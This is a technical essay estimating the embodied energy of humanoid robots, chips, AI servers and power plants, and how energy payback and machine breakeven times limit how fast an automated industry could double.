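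Working around the clock would also wear out the battery. At 1 kW, the robot would fully discharge its battery 12 times a day. Degen and colleagues give lithium-ion cells a life of 1,000–6,000 cycles, so a battery would last between 83 and 500 days. It would supply 2,000–12,000 kWh in that time, and making its replacement would take about 560 kWh, so replacing batteries would add 5–28% to the robot's energy use. Long-lived cells would keep this increase small, and a robot that stayed at one workstation could run from a cable instead.

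The rest of the robot wears out too. In the UR5 simulation, which counted only gear wear, the arm had an 82% chance of running for 36,000 hours without needing any of its six joints replaced. That chance fell to about 30% at the heaviest loads and fastest cycles. According to Fraunhofer IPA, humanoid parts still don't last as long as industry requires. If a humanoid lasted only two years, replacing it would take 5.8 GJ a year in the central case, equal to 18% of the energy it uses to run.

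With the first section's one-year payback time for power plants, an industry whose machines were all like this humanoid would need at least 345 days to double in the central case, 315 days in the low case and 401 days in the high case. Real industries would also use furnaces, presses and trucks, so the robots would have a smaller effect. Making a billion humanoids would take about 11.5 exajoules (billion GJ), roughly 2–3% of the energy that the world's consumers and businesses use in a year. Running them at 1 kW each would take a terawatt, close to a third of the world's average electricity output.

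## How much energy goes into chips, sensors and control electronics?

The humanoid estimate counted 3 kg of electronics at 1,000 MJ/kg, the rate for a laptop. That came to 3 GJ, a quarter of the robot's embodied energy. Adding up the parts gives about 1.4 GJ for a robot with simple controllers and no powerful computer. Its share of the data-centre servers that do its computing adds roughly 1 GJ, but nobody knows how much computing such a robot needs, so this estimate could be a hundred times too low or too high.

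### Why chips take so much energy

Chips start as wafers, thin discs of extremely pure silicon. A modern wafer is 300 mm across and weighs about 128 grams. Making polysilicon takes hundreds of megajoules per kilogram, and a lot of it is wasted when the wafer maker melts it, pulls out a single large crystal, and saws and polishes the crystal into discs. Williams, Ayres and Heller estimated in *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip* (2002) that each kilogram of finished wafer used up 9.4 kg of raw silicon and 2,130 kWh of electricity.

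The chip factory, or fab, then builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch away the unwanted parts and clean the surface. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), processing a wafer takes over 1,000 steps, about 300 chemicals and more than 50 types of equipment.

Each step handles very little material, so the idle-load equation for slow machines applies here too. *The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing* (Rolin, 2025) gives a typical machine power of 5–50 kW. A 20 kW machine that treats 20 wafers an hour uses 1 kWh per wafer, so a thousand such steps use 1,000 kWh per wafer. The most advanced exposure tools, which print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, draw up to 1 MW. They can still save energy overall, because one EUV exposure replaces several exposures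 on older tools. eeNews Europe's *imec's virtual fab models climate impact of chipmaking processes* reports that EUV cut emissions for one generation of chips by reducing the number of steps.

*Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* (Gallagher, 2025) estimates that 40–50% of a chip fab's electricity goes to something other than the process itself. Fans push filtered air through the cleanroom all day, pumps maintain vacuums, chillers remove heat, and other equipment purifies water and gases. A fab without workers would still need filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

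Faulty chips add to the energy of the good ones. Rolin's calculations assume 0.15 defects per square centimetre and use Murphy's formula for the share of chips that work:

yield = [(1 − e^(−AD)) / (AD)]²

Here A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The formula gives a yield of 86% for a 1 cm² chip but only 34% for an 8 cm² chip, about the size of a large AI processor. Makers recover many large chips by switching off the faulty parts and selling the chips with slightly less computing power.

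### From wafer to packaged chip

Williams and his colleagues found that making a 2-gram memory chip of the late 1990s from quartz and then using it took about 1.6 kg of fossil fuel and 72 grams of chemicals. Together these make up the "1.7 kilogram" in their paper's title. Using the chip accounted for 440 grams of the fuel.

For recent chips, the best public figures come from imec, a Belgian research institute that models a typical chip factory, or fab. The industry names chip generations by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Rolin, of imec, put a 28 nm wafer at 816 kg of CO₂-equivalent. About 460 kg of that came from electricity used in the fab, or roughly 920 kWh at the industry average he used, 0.5 kg per kWh. For a 3 nm wafer, imec (2024) gave 1,420 kg, with 72% from electricity, or about 2,000 kWh. That electricity figure may include power grid losses,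 and would be nearer 1,650 kWh without them.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², so these figures can be converted to energy per square centimetre. The table gives delivered energy, with imec's figure for emissions from materials converted to energy at the same rate as electricity. The packaging figure is from 1993 and is probably too low for the newest chips.

| Stage, MJ per cm² of wafer | Late 1990s memory | 28 nm | 3 nm |
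|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chemicals and other materials | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Fab | 6.4 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| Packaging | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 10.3 | 7.9 | 14.1 |

Figures for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC allow a rough check of imec's model. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* puts its renewable electricity use in 2025 at 5.78 billion kWh, or 20.1% of its total, which implies a total of about 28.8 billion kWh. Its plants could make just over 16 million wafers in 2024, according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025). Dividing the two gives about 1,800 kWh per wafer. TSMC also makes many wafers on older nodes, which take less energy, so real fabs may well use more energy than the model implies. However, TSMC's total also includes offices and packaging plants.

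The materials row is the weakest because Williams and his colleagues had no data on purifying chemicals to the grade that fabs need. They used figures for ordinary industrial grades and called their total a lower bound. If purifying each kilogram of chemicals takes 50 kWh, as it does for one silicon compound, the delivered energy of their chip rises from about 17 to 27 MJ.

### Why energy per kilogram misleads

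The memory chip's 17 MJ is equivalent to about 8,300 MJ/kg, or roughly 21,000 MJ/kg of primary energy. Multiplying a robot's weight by either figure would give a meaningless estimate, because a chip's energy depends on its area and number of layers, and hardly at all on its mass. Farhang Shadman, who directed a research centre on cleaner chipmaking, told Salon (2002) that weight "is not a logical basis for normalizing the environmental impact".

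| Item | Energy | Mass | MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² of processed 3 nm wafer | 13 MJ | 0.18 g | 72,000 |
| The same piece ground to 0.1 mm thick | 13 MJ | 0.023 g | 560,000 |
| A working 1 cm² chip in a 2 g package | 18 MJ | 2 g | 8,900 |
| A server with eight AI processors | 30 GJ | 130 kg | 230 |

Chipmakers routinely grind wafers thinner before packaging. Grinding takes almost no energy, but it leaves so much less silicon that the energy per kilogram rises nearly eightfold. The server contains far more silicon than the single chip, but its steel case and metal heat sinks bring its average energy per kilogram below a laptop's.

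Energy per chip is more useful if the chip's size is stated. *A Life-Cycle Energy and Inventory Analysis of Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametron Circuits* (2023) gives 0.25 kWh (0.9 MJ) as the energy needed to make and package a small conventional processor. An 8 cm² chip at 3 nm would take about 430 MJ at a 34% yield, or 190 MJ if switching off faulty parts made 80% of the chips usable.

### AI processors and servers

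Most published figures for AI hardware are for carbon emissions rather than energy, and some have little evidence behind them. Many studies used 150 kg of CO₂-equivalent for a graphics processor (GPU). Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, point out that the original source called this value arbitrary. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (2026) still uses it for one GPU and extrapolates to 200 kg for the newer Nvidia H100.

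Schneider and colleagues at Google used the company's own manufacturing data for five generations of its AI processors, called TPUs. Making and transporting one TPU emitted 208–585 kg of CO₂-equivalent. For a complete machine, with four or eight TPUs and a host computer, the figure was 2,300–4,672 kg. Memory accounted for about 38% of the manufacturing emissions on average.

*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates a graphics card's emissions by adding up its parts: 1.97 kg per square centimetre of processor, 3.45 kg per square centimetre of memory, and 33.4 kg for the circuit board, casing and heat sink. An H100 has an 8.14 cm² processor and 80 GB of memory, which takes about 43 cm² of silicon at the paper's assumed density. The total is about 197 kg, three quarters of it from memory. That share is probably too high, because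 the paper uses an average memory density for 2015–2021 and newer memory fits more data into the same area.

Making eight such cards and a typical Google host computer emits roughly 2.8 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, of which the host accounts for about 1,200 kg. At 0.10–0.14 kg per megajoule, making the server took 20–28 GJ. Google's highest-emission machine would take 33–47 GJ at the same rates. The calculations below use 30 GJ. Some of these emissions are gases that escape from the fab and don't come from energy use, so the conversion probably overstates the energy a little. Based on Google's figures, the data-centre building would add roughly a fifth.

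### Boards, motor drives and sensors

Most of the electronics in a robot are much simpler than a GPU. Each joint needs a motor drive, which switches the battery's current on and off thousands of times a second to control the motor. The switches are power transistors, silicon chips that carry large currents and need far fewer layers than a processor. They sit on a circuit board made of layers of copper and glass-fibre resin, next to capacitors and coils that smooth the current.

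Cameras contain an image-sensor chip behind a lens. A common kind of force sensor is a metal part with thin foil strips glued to it. The strips' electrical resistance changes as the metal bends. Most of the sensor's mass is machined metal, so apart from a small amplifier chip, it takes little more energy to make than an ordinary metal part.

*Architecture Carbon Tool v3* (Lee, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) models each part's emissions from the property that best predicts them, using area for processors and circuit boards and weight for capacitors and cases. The estimate below takes the same approach for a humanoid with 30 motors. The quantities are assumptions, and the figures for boards and for capacitors and similar parts are rough engineering values that could be wrong by a factor of two.

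| Part | Amount | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the motor drives | 60 cm² at 8 MJ/cm² | 0.48 GJ |
| Circuit boards | 0.2 m² at 2,000 MJ/m² | 0.40 GJ |
| Capacitors, coils, connectors, heat sinks, cases | 2 kg at 150 MJ/kg | 0.30 GJ |
| Camera, force and motion sensor chips | 10 cm² at 8 MJ/cm² | 0.08 GJ |
| Control processor and memory | 10 cm² at 14 MJ/cm² | 0.14 GJ |
| Total | about 3 kg | 1.4 GJ |

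The motor drives and boards take most of the energy, and the sensors take very little. The total is just below the 1.5–6 GJ range in the previous section. A powerful onboard computer with 64 GB of memory would add about 1 GJ, based on Morand and colleagues' figures, and bring the total close to that section's central value of 3 GJ. The laptop rate is therefore reasonable for a robot that does its own computing but too high for one that relies on a data centre.

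### The computing behind each robot

Binder assumes that one server with eight AI processors can replace over a hundred workers. The server runs at about 30 petaflops (30 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second). He assumes that matching a human brain takes 1 petaflop, which the researcher Joseph Carlsmith judged plausibly enough in a 2020 report. A person works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23 petaflops, and the server can replace about 130.

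A robot that works around the clock uses a full petaflop, or one thirtieth of a server's capacity, so its share of the server's 30 GJ of embodied energy is 1 GJ. But Carlsmith's plausible range is 0.01 to 100 petaflops. The table adds this share to the 1.4 GJ for onboard electronics, with 8.5 GJ for the body and battery as before.

| Computing per robot | Servers | All electronics | Whole robot | Electronics share |
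|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple controllers only) | 0 | 1.4 GJ | 9.9 GJ | 14% |
| 0.01 petaflops | 0.01 GJ | 1.4 GJ | 9.9 GJ | 14% |
| 1 petaflop | 1 GJ | 2.4 GJ | 10.9 GJ | 22% |
| 10 petaflops | 10 GJ | 11.4 GJ | 19.9 GJ | 57% |
| 100 petaflops | 100 GJ | 101 GJ | 110 GJ | 92% |

Electronics make up more than half of the total embodied energy once each robot needs more than about 7 petaflops of computing power. That threshold would be about 11 petaflops if the server took 20 GJ to make, and about 4.5 petaflops if it took 47 GJ.

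From one recent generation of Google's TPUs to the next, peak computing speed rose 4.7-fold while manufacturing emissions rose only 1.8-fold, according to Schneider and colleagues. Emissions per unit of computing speed therefore fell by about 60%.

Running the servers takes much more energy than making them. Binder puts a server's power at about 12 kW, so in 29 days a server uses as much energy as it took to make. One robot's share of that power is 400 W, on top of the 1 kW the robot draws. Assuming the first section's energy payback time of one year, the power plants that supply those 400 W embody 12.6 GJ, more than the robot and its share of the server combined. At 10 petaflops per robot, the plants would embody 126 GJ.

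Adding servers makes the robots use 40% more electricity for the same physical work, which raises e, the energy needed to make everything they build. If e were left unchanged in the doubling-time formula, the industry would wrongly seem to grow faster, because servers have a very short breakeven time and lower the average e/p. With simple controllers, a robot and the plants that power it embody about 41 GJ. One petaflop of computing raises this by a third, to about 55 GJ, and 10 petaflops would more than quadruple it.

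## How long does a power plant take to repay the energy used to build it?

The calculations so far have assumed that a power plant repays the energy used to build it in one year, which is about right for a solar farm in a sunny place. A wind turbine takes roughly five to nine months, and a nuclear plant perhaps two to eight months. A gas plant repays the energy in its hardware in about three weeks, but it needs fuel for as long as it runs. Storing enough solar power to run a factory through the night adds about half a year to the solar farm's payback time.

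Payback time is the energy used to build a plant divided by the energy it delivers per year, so it doesn't depend on how long the plant lasts. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, gives a payback time of about one year for a silicon system in Sicily. Over 20 years, that system could produce twenty times the energy invested in it. Most of that return comes too late to help a fast-growing industry. If an industry doubles every year, half of its plants are always less than a year old.

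### A solar farm, piece by piece

Manufacturers make the wafers for silicon panels much like chip wafers, but slice them much thinner. IEA PVPS (2026) assumes wafers 130 micrometres thick and cuts about 50 micrometres wide, so sawing turns more than a quarter of the silicon into dust. Little of the dust goes back into new crystals, because it is too impure. Cell factories then add the layers and metal contacts that collect the current. Panel factories seal the cells in plastic behind a sheet of glass.

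The table below counts the delivered energy for one square metre of a solar farm. It assumes an efficiency of 23.2%, the average that IEA PVPS gives for 2024 panels with TOPCon cells, a design that is replacing older ones. At that efficiency, a square metre produces 232 watts in full sun.

| Part | Amount per m² | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 0.46 kg | 144 MJ |
| Growing and slicing the crystal | | 32 MJ |
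| Making the cells | 0.92 m² of cells | 75 MJ |
| Glass | 7.8 kg | 117 MJ |
| Aluminium frame | 1.5 kg | 125 MJ |
| Plastics and copper | 1.7 kg | 127 MJ |
| Panel assembly | | 13 MJ |
| Steel mounting | 8 kg | 200 MJ |
| Inverters, cables, transport, installation | | 110 MJ |
| Total | | 943 MJ |

The amount of polysilicon and the weights of the panel's other materials come from Fraunhofer ISE. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) gives the energy figures for the factory steps other than cell-making. The polysilicon figure is 310 MJ/kg, compared with the 280 MJ/kg used earlier, because it includes the heat used by the purification plant. The last two rows before the total are rough engineering estimates.

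The electricity needed to make cells is also uncertain. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) gives 16.6 or 19.9 kWh per square metre of TOPCon cell, depending on the process, while the 2024 dataset gave 9.7 kWh for silicon cells generally. Stucki's table cites a study of 2018 manufacturing costs for the electricity figure, although most of the other entries come from recent factory data. Using the lower figure would cut the total by only 3%.

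Polysilicon accounts for about 15% of the total, and ordinary glass, plastic, aluminium and steel for about 60%. Making the polysilicon in a fluidised bed instead of by the Siemens process would shorten the payback time by about 25 days at a sunny site. Removing the aluminium frame would save about 40 days, and IEA PVPS notes that some panels already have no continuous frame.

### Two ways to count the same panel

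This payback calculation assumes that each square metre receives 1,700 kWh of sunlight a year, roughly what southern Europe gets. Fraunhofer ISE compares studies using the same figure and an initial loss of 20% to heat, wiring and other causes. Each square metre of panel then delivers 1,700 × 0.232 × 0.8, or about 316 kWh (1,136 MJ) a year.

Studies of solar power usually measure both the energy used to build a panel and the panel's output as primary energy, so they also convert the output into the fuel it would replace. Fraunhofer ISE assumes that grid power stations turn 35% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so each unit of solar electricity counts as 2.9 units of primary energy. About 400 of the 943 MJ in the table is electricity, and the rest is fuel burned for heat or used as a raw material. The total primary energy is therefore 400/0.35 + 543, or 1,686 MJ.

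| Energy in | Energy out per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, 1,686 MJ | Primary, 3,246 MJ | 0.52 years |
| Delivered, 943 MJ | Delivered, 1,136 MJ | 0.83 years |
| Primary, 1,686 MJ | Delivered, 1,136 MJ | 1.48 years |

The last row mixes the two conventions, so its payback time is 2.9 times as long as the first row's for the same panel and embodied energy. Dividing a study's primary-energy total by a panel's electrical output causes this error.

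The gap between the two consistent methods depends on how much of the factories' energy is electricity. If the factories ran entirely on electricity, the factor of 2.9 would cancel and both methods would give the same answer. If they used only fuel, the delivered figure would be 2.9 times the primary one. For this panel, it is 1.6 times the primary figure.

The delivered figure applies to an industry that runs on its own panels. The primary convention credits a panel with the fuel that a power station would otherwise have burned, but this industry has no such power station. It has to make the next panel with the 1,136 MJ of electricity it gets a year. It would also have to replace the fuels in the table with electricity. Some replacements take less energy, such as hydrogen in steelmaking, and others take more, such as making plastics without oil.

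### Published values for solar

Stucki and colleagues' 2024 assessment gives a primary-energy payback time of 1.0 year for single-crystal silicon panels. It covers a small rooftop system in Europe, including cables, mounting and inverter, with a yield of 976 kWh a year per kilowatt of panels and a panel life of 30 years. Cadmium telluride thin-film panels, which need no polysilicon or wafers, have a payback time of 0.8 years in the same assessment.

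At that European site, the panel in the table would take 0.72 years to repay its energy in primary terms, 28% less than the published 1.0 year. The published system used thicker wafers and panels that were 20.9% efficient. A short list of materials like the one above also leaves out energy used by some suppliers. Converting the published figure to delivered energy and to the sunnier site gives about 1.15 years. A reasonable range for a solar farm at a sunny site is therefore 0.83–1.15 years, or 10–14 months.

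Newer data suggest that the lower end of the range may be more accurate. Stucki puts the life-cycle emissions of a rooftop system at 19.7 grams of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, down from 35.8 grams in the 2024 assessment. Part of the difference comes from modelling a larger system. IEA PVPS also warns that the new data may be biased towards cleaner supply chains, because they come from factories whose panels competed in French tenders that reward low carbon emissions. The newest summary of Fraunhofer's *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) still gives a payback time of about one year, depending on location.

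A solar system's energy payback time depends on local sunlight and on the efficiency of the local grid. According to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), Fraunhofer's researchers calculated 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 years for the same system in Canada. India is sunnier, but it doesn't get three times as much sunlight. Fraunhofer ISE explains that an inefficient grid also shortens the payback time, since each unit of solar electricity then replaces more fuel. India generates most of its electricity from coal, while Canada generates most of its from hydropower. A self-powered industry would benefit from India's sunshine but not from its inefficient power stations.

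### Wind and hydropower

A 4-megawatt wind turbine on land might contain 530 tonnes of steel and iron (including the steel in its foundation), 55 tonnes of glass-fibre composite, 1,200 tonnes of concrete, 15 tonnes of aluminium and 10 tonnes of copper. These are round figures for a typical turbine. With composite at 100 MJ/kg and concrete at 1 MJ/kg, making the materials takes about 20 TJ (a terajoule is a million megajoules). Manufacturing and installation might raise that to 30 TJ. If the turbine averages 35% of its full power, it delivers 44 TJ a year, which repays the energy used for its materials in about five months and the full 30 TJ in about eight.

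Emissions data provide a rough check. Stucki gives 14.1 grams of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour for wind power. If each megajoule used to build and maintain the turbines emits 0.10–0.14 kg, the range used earlier for AI servers, the energy used equals 3–4% of their lifetime output, or seven to nine months of output over an assumed 20-year life.

The same check shows why low emissions per kilowatt-hour don't guarantee a short payback time. Hydropower has the lowest figure in Stucki's comparison, at 4.6 grams, but a dam can last 80 years or more. Over 80 years, those emissions correspond to a payback time of nine months to a year, about the same as solar. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the CO₂ from making cement comes from limestone rather than fuel. Still, much of hydropower's advantage comes from its long life, which matters little to an industry that doubles every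 year.

### Why gas and nuclear plants have cheap hardware

A large gas turbine produces about a kilowatt per kilogram of its mass. Each square metre of the solar panel in the example weighs 11.6 kg and delivers an average of 36 W, or about 3 W/kg. A solar farm needs much more material for the same power because sunlight is spread thinly, while natural gas is concentrated enough for a turbine to burn a lot of it in a small space.

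A gas plant that also runs a steam turbine on its exhaust heat needs roughly 30 tonnes of steel and 100 tonnes of concrete per megawatt. If manufacturing doubles the energy embodied in the steel, the plant embodies about 1.4 TJ per megawatt. Running at 85% of capacity, it delivers that much electricity in 19 days.

That figure ignores the fuel. At 55% efficiency, the plant burns 1.8 units of gas for every unit of electricity, so it would never produce as much energy as it used if the gas counted as an input. Payback calculations leave the gas out because nobody had to make it. They should still include the energy embodied in wells and pipelines, and the energy used to find, extract, clean and pump the gas, which is typically 5–10% of the energy the gas contains. A growing industry would have to keep drilling to supply new plants and replace declining wells.

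Stucki and colleagues point to the same split in emissions. Almost all of a solar system's emissions come from making it, while most emissions from fossil and nuclear plants come from running them and supplying their fuel.

Proven gas reserves would last roughly 50 years at today's rate of use, or about five if consumption doubled every year. Gas could therefore speed up an automated industry's first few doublings, but it couldn't power many more.

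Nuclear plants use far less fuel. A one-gigawatt reactor needs about 20 tonnes of enriched uranium a year. Enriching it with modern centrifuges takes about 0.1% of the reactor's output, compared with around 4% in the older gaseous diffusion plants. Mining and processing the uranium takes perhaps another 1%.

The energy used to build a reactor is much less certain. A gigawatt plant might contain 60,000 tonnes of steel and 400,000 tonnes of concrete. Multiplying the energy in the steel by 2.5 to allow for manufacturing gives about 3.7 PJ (a petajoule is a billion megajoules). The plant delivers 28 PJ a year, so it would repay this in seven weeks. The energy can also be estimated from the plant's cost. At $6,000 per kilowatt and 3 MJ per dollar, roughly the figure derived from the emissions of American machine tools, building the reactor takes 18 PJ, which it repays in almost eight months. This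 estimate includes engineering, inspections and years of site work that the materials estimate leaves out, but it is probably too high because much of the money pays for skilled labour.

| Plant | Running conditions | Payback time, delivered energy |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | 1,700 kWh of sunlight per m² a year | 10–14 months |
| Onshore wind | 35% of capacity | 5–9 months |
| Nuclear | 90% of capacity | 2–8 months |
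| Gas | 85% of capacity | 3 weeks, plus fuel supply |

### Storage and transmission

The solar figure does not include storage. If a factory needs a steady kilowatt day and night, about 60% of its electricity, or 14 kWh a day, has to pass through a battery, which needs a capacity of about 16 kWh to avoid draining completely. At 1,000 MJ per kWh of capacity, the middle of the range given earlier for lithium-ion cells, making the battery takes 16 GJ. The factory uses 31.6 GJ a year, so the battery adds 0.51 years to the payback time.

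The battery also loses about a tenth of the energy that passes through it, so the solar farm needs 6–7% more panels. Together these effects raise the farm's payback time from 0.83 to about 1.4 years, with a range of roughly 1.2 to 1.9 years depending on the battery and the panels. A battery this size covers one night, so the factory would still need to slow down in cloudy weather or have more panels than sunny days require.

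Running the factory only when the sun shines would avoid the battery but leave the machines idle most of the time. A solar farm at the sunny site averages only about a sixth of its peak output, so machines able to use the whole midday peak would also average a sixth of their capacity, and their breakeven time would be six times as long. In the first section's example, that raises e/p from 116 to about 700 days, while the battery and its losses add only about 200 days. Skipping the battery saves energy only for machines with a breakeven time of less than about 40 days.

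Long power lines add much less. A high-voltage direct-current line that carries 8 gigawatts might need 35 tonnes of aluminium and 65 tonnes of steel per kilometre. Building 1,000 km of it, including foundations and the converter stations at each end, takes about 6 PJ. If the batteries are at the solar farm, the line can run at full capacity day and night, and it adds 9 days to the payback time. Without batteries, it would carry a sixth as much energy and add 52 days. Transmission losses of around 4% add about 12 more days.

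With the first section's machines and full reinvestment, a solar-powered industry without storage would take at least 291 days to double. Adding the battery raises that minimum to about 430 days.

### When an energy source uses more than it yields

If an energy source grows at rate r and its plants have an energy payback time of T, building new plants uses a share r × T of its output. When r is greater than 1/T, this share is greater than 1, so the source takes more energy from the rest of the economy than it supplies. Energy analysts call this "energy cannibalism". With a payback time of one year, it happens if the source doubles in less than 8.3 months.

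Dale and Benson estimate that the solar industry was over this limit around 2008, because it was growing quickly and panels took much longer to repay their energy. Fraunhofer ISE reports that manufacturers used about 16 grams of silicon per watt in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2024. At today's 310 MJ/kg, a panel at the sunny site would take a full year to repay the energy used to make 16 grams and about a month and a half to repay 2 grams, before counting the rest of the panel. The true figure for 2004 was higher, because purifying silicon then took about twice as much electricity.

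Fraunhofer ISE also finds that, over 24 years, the energy payback time of rooftop systems fell by 12.8% each time cumulative production doubled. Thinner wafers and more efficient cells may explain much of this trend. Wafers can't keep getting thinner forever, and the glass, aluminium and steel that now dominate the total embodied energy have less room for improvement.

The solar industry is now well below the limit. According to Fraunhofer ISE, solar plants generated 1,642 TWh in 2023, and the world installed 456 GW of new panels that year. The average panel produced roughly 1,240 kWh per kilowatt of capacity. At that yield, the payback time is 0.9–1.3 years in delivered energy, so building the new plants took about 500–700 TWh, or 30–45% of what existing plants generated.

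That share has probably fallen since. Installed capacity grew from about 2.16 terawatts at the end of 2024 to about 2.8 in 2025, according to Fraunhofer ISE and Wambach and Libby (2026), in *Advances in Photovoltaic Module Recycling*. At that pace, building new plants uses about a quarter to a third of solar output. Philipps and Warmuth put the market's growth at about 27% a year. At that rate, the industry would use more energy than it produced only if its energy payback time were longer than 4.2 years.

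The solar industry produces more energy than it uses, but it doesn't run on its own output. Chinese factories make about 80% of the world's panels and run largely on coal power, while about half of all panels are installed outside China. The calculations show only that solar output could cover the energy used to expand the industry.

### Energy spent years in advance

The limit of 1/T assumes that a plant starts producing as soon as its builders have spent the energy. In practice there is a lag. While the builders wait, the industry could have put the same energy into something that was already growing, so energy spent L years early costs e^(rL) times as much (e here is the mathematical constant 2.718, not embodied energy). The maximum growth rate then satisfies:

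r × T × e^(rL) = 1

The lag between spending energy on construction and generating power affects nuclear plants most. If a reactor takes six years to build and its builders spend the energy evenly over that time, the average lag is three years. This raises the shortest doubling time from about a month to 11 months if the payback time is seven weeks, and from about five months to 19 months if the payback time is almost eight months.

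A solar farm with batteries takes 1.4 years to repay the energy used to build it, but builders can finish one quickly. If it starts running an average of six months after its materials are made, an industry powered by such farms could double in about 15 months at the fastest, which is in the middle of the range for nuclear. A nuclear plant takes much less energy to build, but an industry powered by reactors would double no sooner unless builders finished them much faster.

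## How long must a factory run to use as much energy as it took to build?

Most industrial equipment has to run for between two weeks and two years to use as much energy as it took to build. This breakeven time is e/p in the doubling-time formula. A short breakeven time generally helps growth, because a small stock of machinery can then use a lot of energy to make new equipment.

### Why fast growth makes factories costly in energy

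Suppose a machine took B megajoules to build and makes n products a day, using u megajoules on each. If it runs for t days before it wears out, the energy per product, including a share of the machine, is:

u + B/(n × t) = u × (1 + breakeven time/t)

The breakeven time here is B/(n × u), which equals e/p. The machines in the first section's example break even in 116 days. If they last 20 years, building them adds only 1.6% to the energy needed to make their products, so a study of a slow-growing economy can leave out the energy used to build machines with little error.

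A fast-growing industry can't spread a machine's embodied energy over 20 years. At a growth rate of r per day, it has to build r new machines a day for each existing one. This takes r × B megajoules a day, which is divided among the n products the existing machine makes that day, so 1/r replaces t in the formula. Under steady growth, 1/r is also the average age of the machines. If the industry doubles every year, 1/r is 527 days, and most of its machines have made only a small part of their potential lifetime output.

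| Growth | Energy spread over | Added, 16-day breakeven | Added, 116-day breakeven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, machines last 20 years | 7,305 days | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Doubling every year | 527 days | 3% | 22% |
| Doubling every 3 months | 132 days | 12% | 88% |
| Doubling every month | 44 days | 36% | 264% |

These percentages count only the machines that make the product. The industry also has to build the machines that make those machines, and so on. If all these machines have the same breakeven time, the total is x + x² + x³ + …, where x is the percentage in the table. Including them all raises 22% to 28%, and 88% to more than 700%. At 264% the series has no finite sum, so the industry can't grow that fast. If the machines have a 116-day breakeven time, the industry can't double in less than 80 days (0.693 × 116), even if power plants took no energy to build.

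### Power per kilogram, and hours per week

The table below gives breakeven times for five kinds of equipment. The server and robot figures come from the earlier estimates. The last two rows use 60 MJ/kg, the middle of the range for ordinary machinery, and rounded power figures.

| Equipment | Power while working | Embodied energy | Breakeven, running nonstop | Breakeven, 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
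| AI server | 92 W/kg | 230 MJ/kg | 29 days | 122 days |
| Humanoid robot | 15 W/kg | 177 MJ/kg | 133 days | 559 days |
| Small robot arm (UR5) | 5.7 W/kg | 110 MJ/kg | 223 days | 938 days |
| Machine tool | 10 W/kg | 60 MJ/kg | 69 days | 292 days |
| Excavator | 2.5 W/kg | 60 MJ/kg | 278 days | 1,167 days |

Running machines nonstop instead of 40 hours a week cuts every breakeven time to about a quarter, without any change to the machines. This is the easiest improvement for an industry that doesn't rely on human shifts.

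As with the humanoid, a shorter breakeven time is no improvement if the machine just uses more power to do the same work, as an excavator does when it idles.

### An aluminium cell, part by part

Breakeven times can be short, as in Binder's estimate for a Hall-Héroult cell, the pot of molten salt that turns alumina into aluminium. The estimate is for a minimal design that has to last only one year.

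| Part | Mass | Embodied energy |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon blocks | 44.9 t | 1,570 GJ |
| Steel shell, supports and hoods | 27.0 t | 360 GJ |
| Aluminium conductors | 4.3 t | 327 GJ |
| Molten salt | 14.0 t | 210 GJ |
| Brick lining | 24.7 t | 74 GJ |
| Concrete foundation | 86.4 t | 71 GJ |
| Copper, silicon and iron in the power converter | 0.5 t | 22 GJ |
| Total | 202 t | about 2,630 GJ |

The cell makes about 810 tonnes of aluminium a year. At 76 MJ/kg, that metal embodies roughly 62 TJ. The cell itself embodies 2.6 TJ, so it takes about 16 days to make aluminium with the same embodied energy.

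The cell uses 62 TJ a year, an average of about 2 MW. That is 9.7 W/kg, no more than a lathe draws while cutting. The cell breaks even quickly because more than three quarters of its mass is concrete, carbon and brick, which brings its average embodied energy down to 13 MJ/kg.

The 16-day estimate is probably too short for a real smelter, because the 76 MJ/kg includes refining the alumina, which happens in another plant. Counting only the roughly 60 MJ/kg that a cell itself consumes gives about 20 days. The parts list also leaves out the building, cranes and gas-cleaning equipment.

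### Designed plants and today's industries

Binder estimated breakeven times in the same way for 36 processes to work out how fast a solar industry redesigned for speed could grow. He had Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 size the lightest plant that could do each job at today's efficiency and last a year.

For comparison, he calculated a similar figure for existing industries from the 2017 US input-output tables. He divided the electricity embodied in each industry's buildings and equipment by the electricity embodied in the goods and services it buys in a year. The calculation assumes that the economy runs on electricity and that factories work the long hours they would in a national emergency.

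| Process | Designed plant | Closest existing industry | Existing industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel refining | 12 days | Nonferrous metal refining | 72 days |
| Aluminium smelting | 16 days | Alumina and aluminium | 38 days |
| Copper smelting and refining | 21 days | Nonferrous metal refining | 72 days |
| Battery coolers | 28 days | Air-conditioning and heating equipment | 88 days |
| Local delivery | 38 days | Trucking | 732 days |
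| Battery assembly | 40 days | Battery manufacturing | 42 days |
| Transmission towers | 78 days | Metal coating and heat treatment | 84 days |
| Battery catalyst | 150 days | Basic inorganic chemicals | 103 days |
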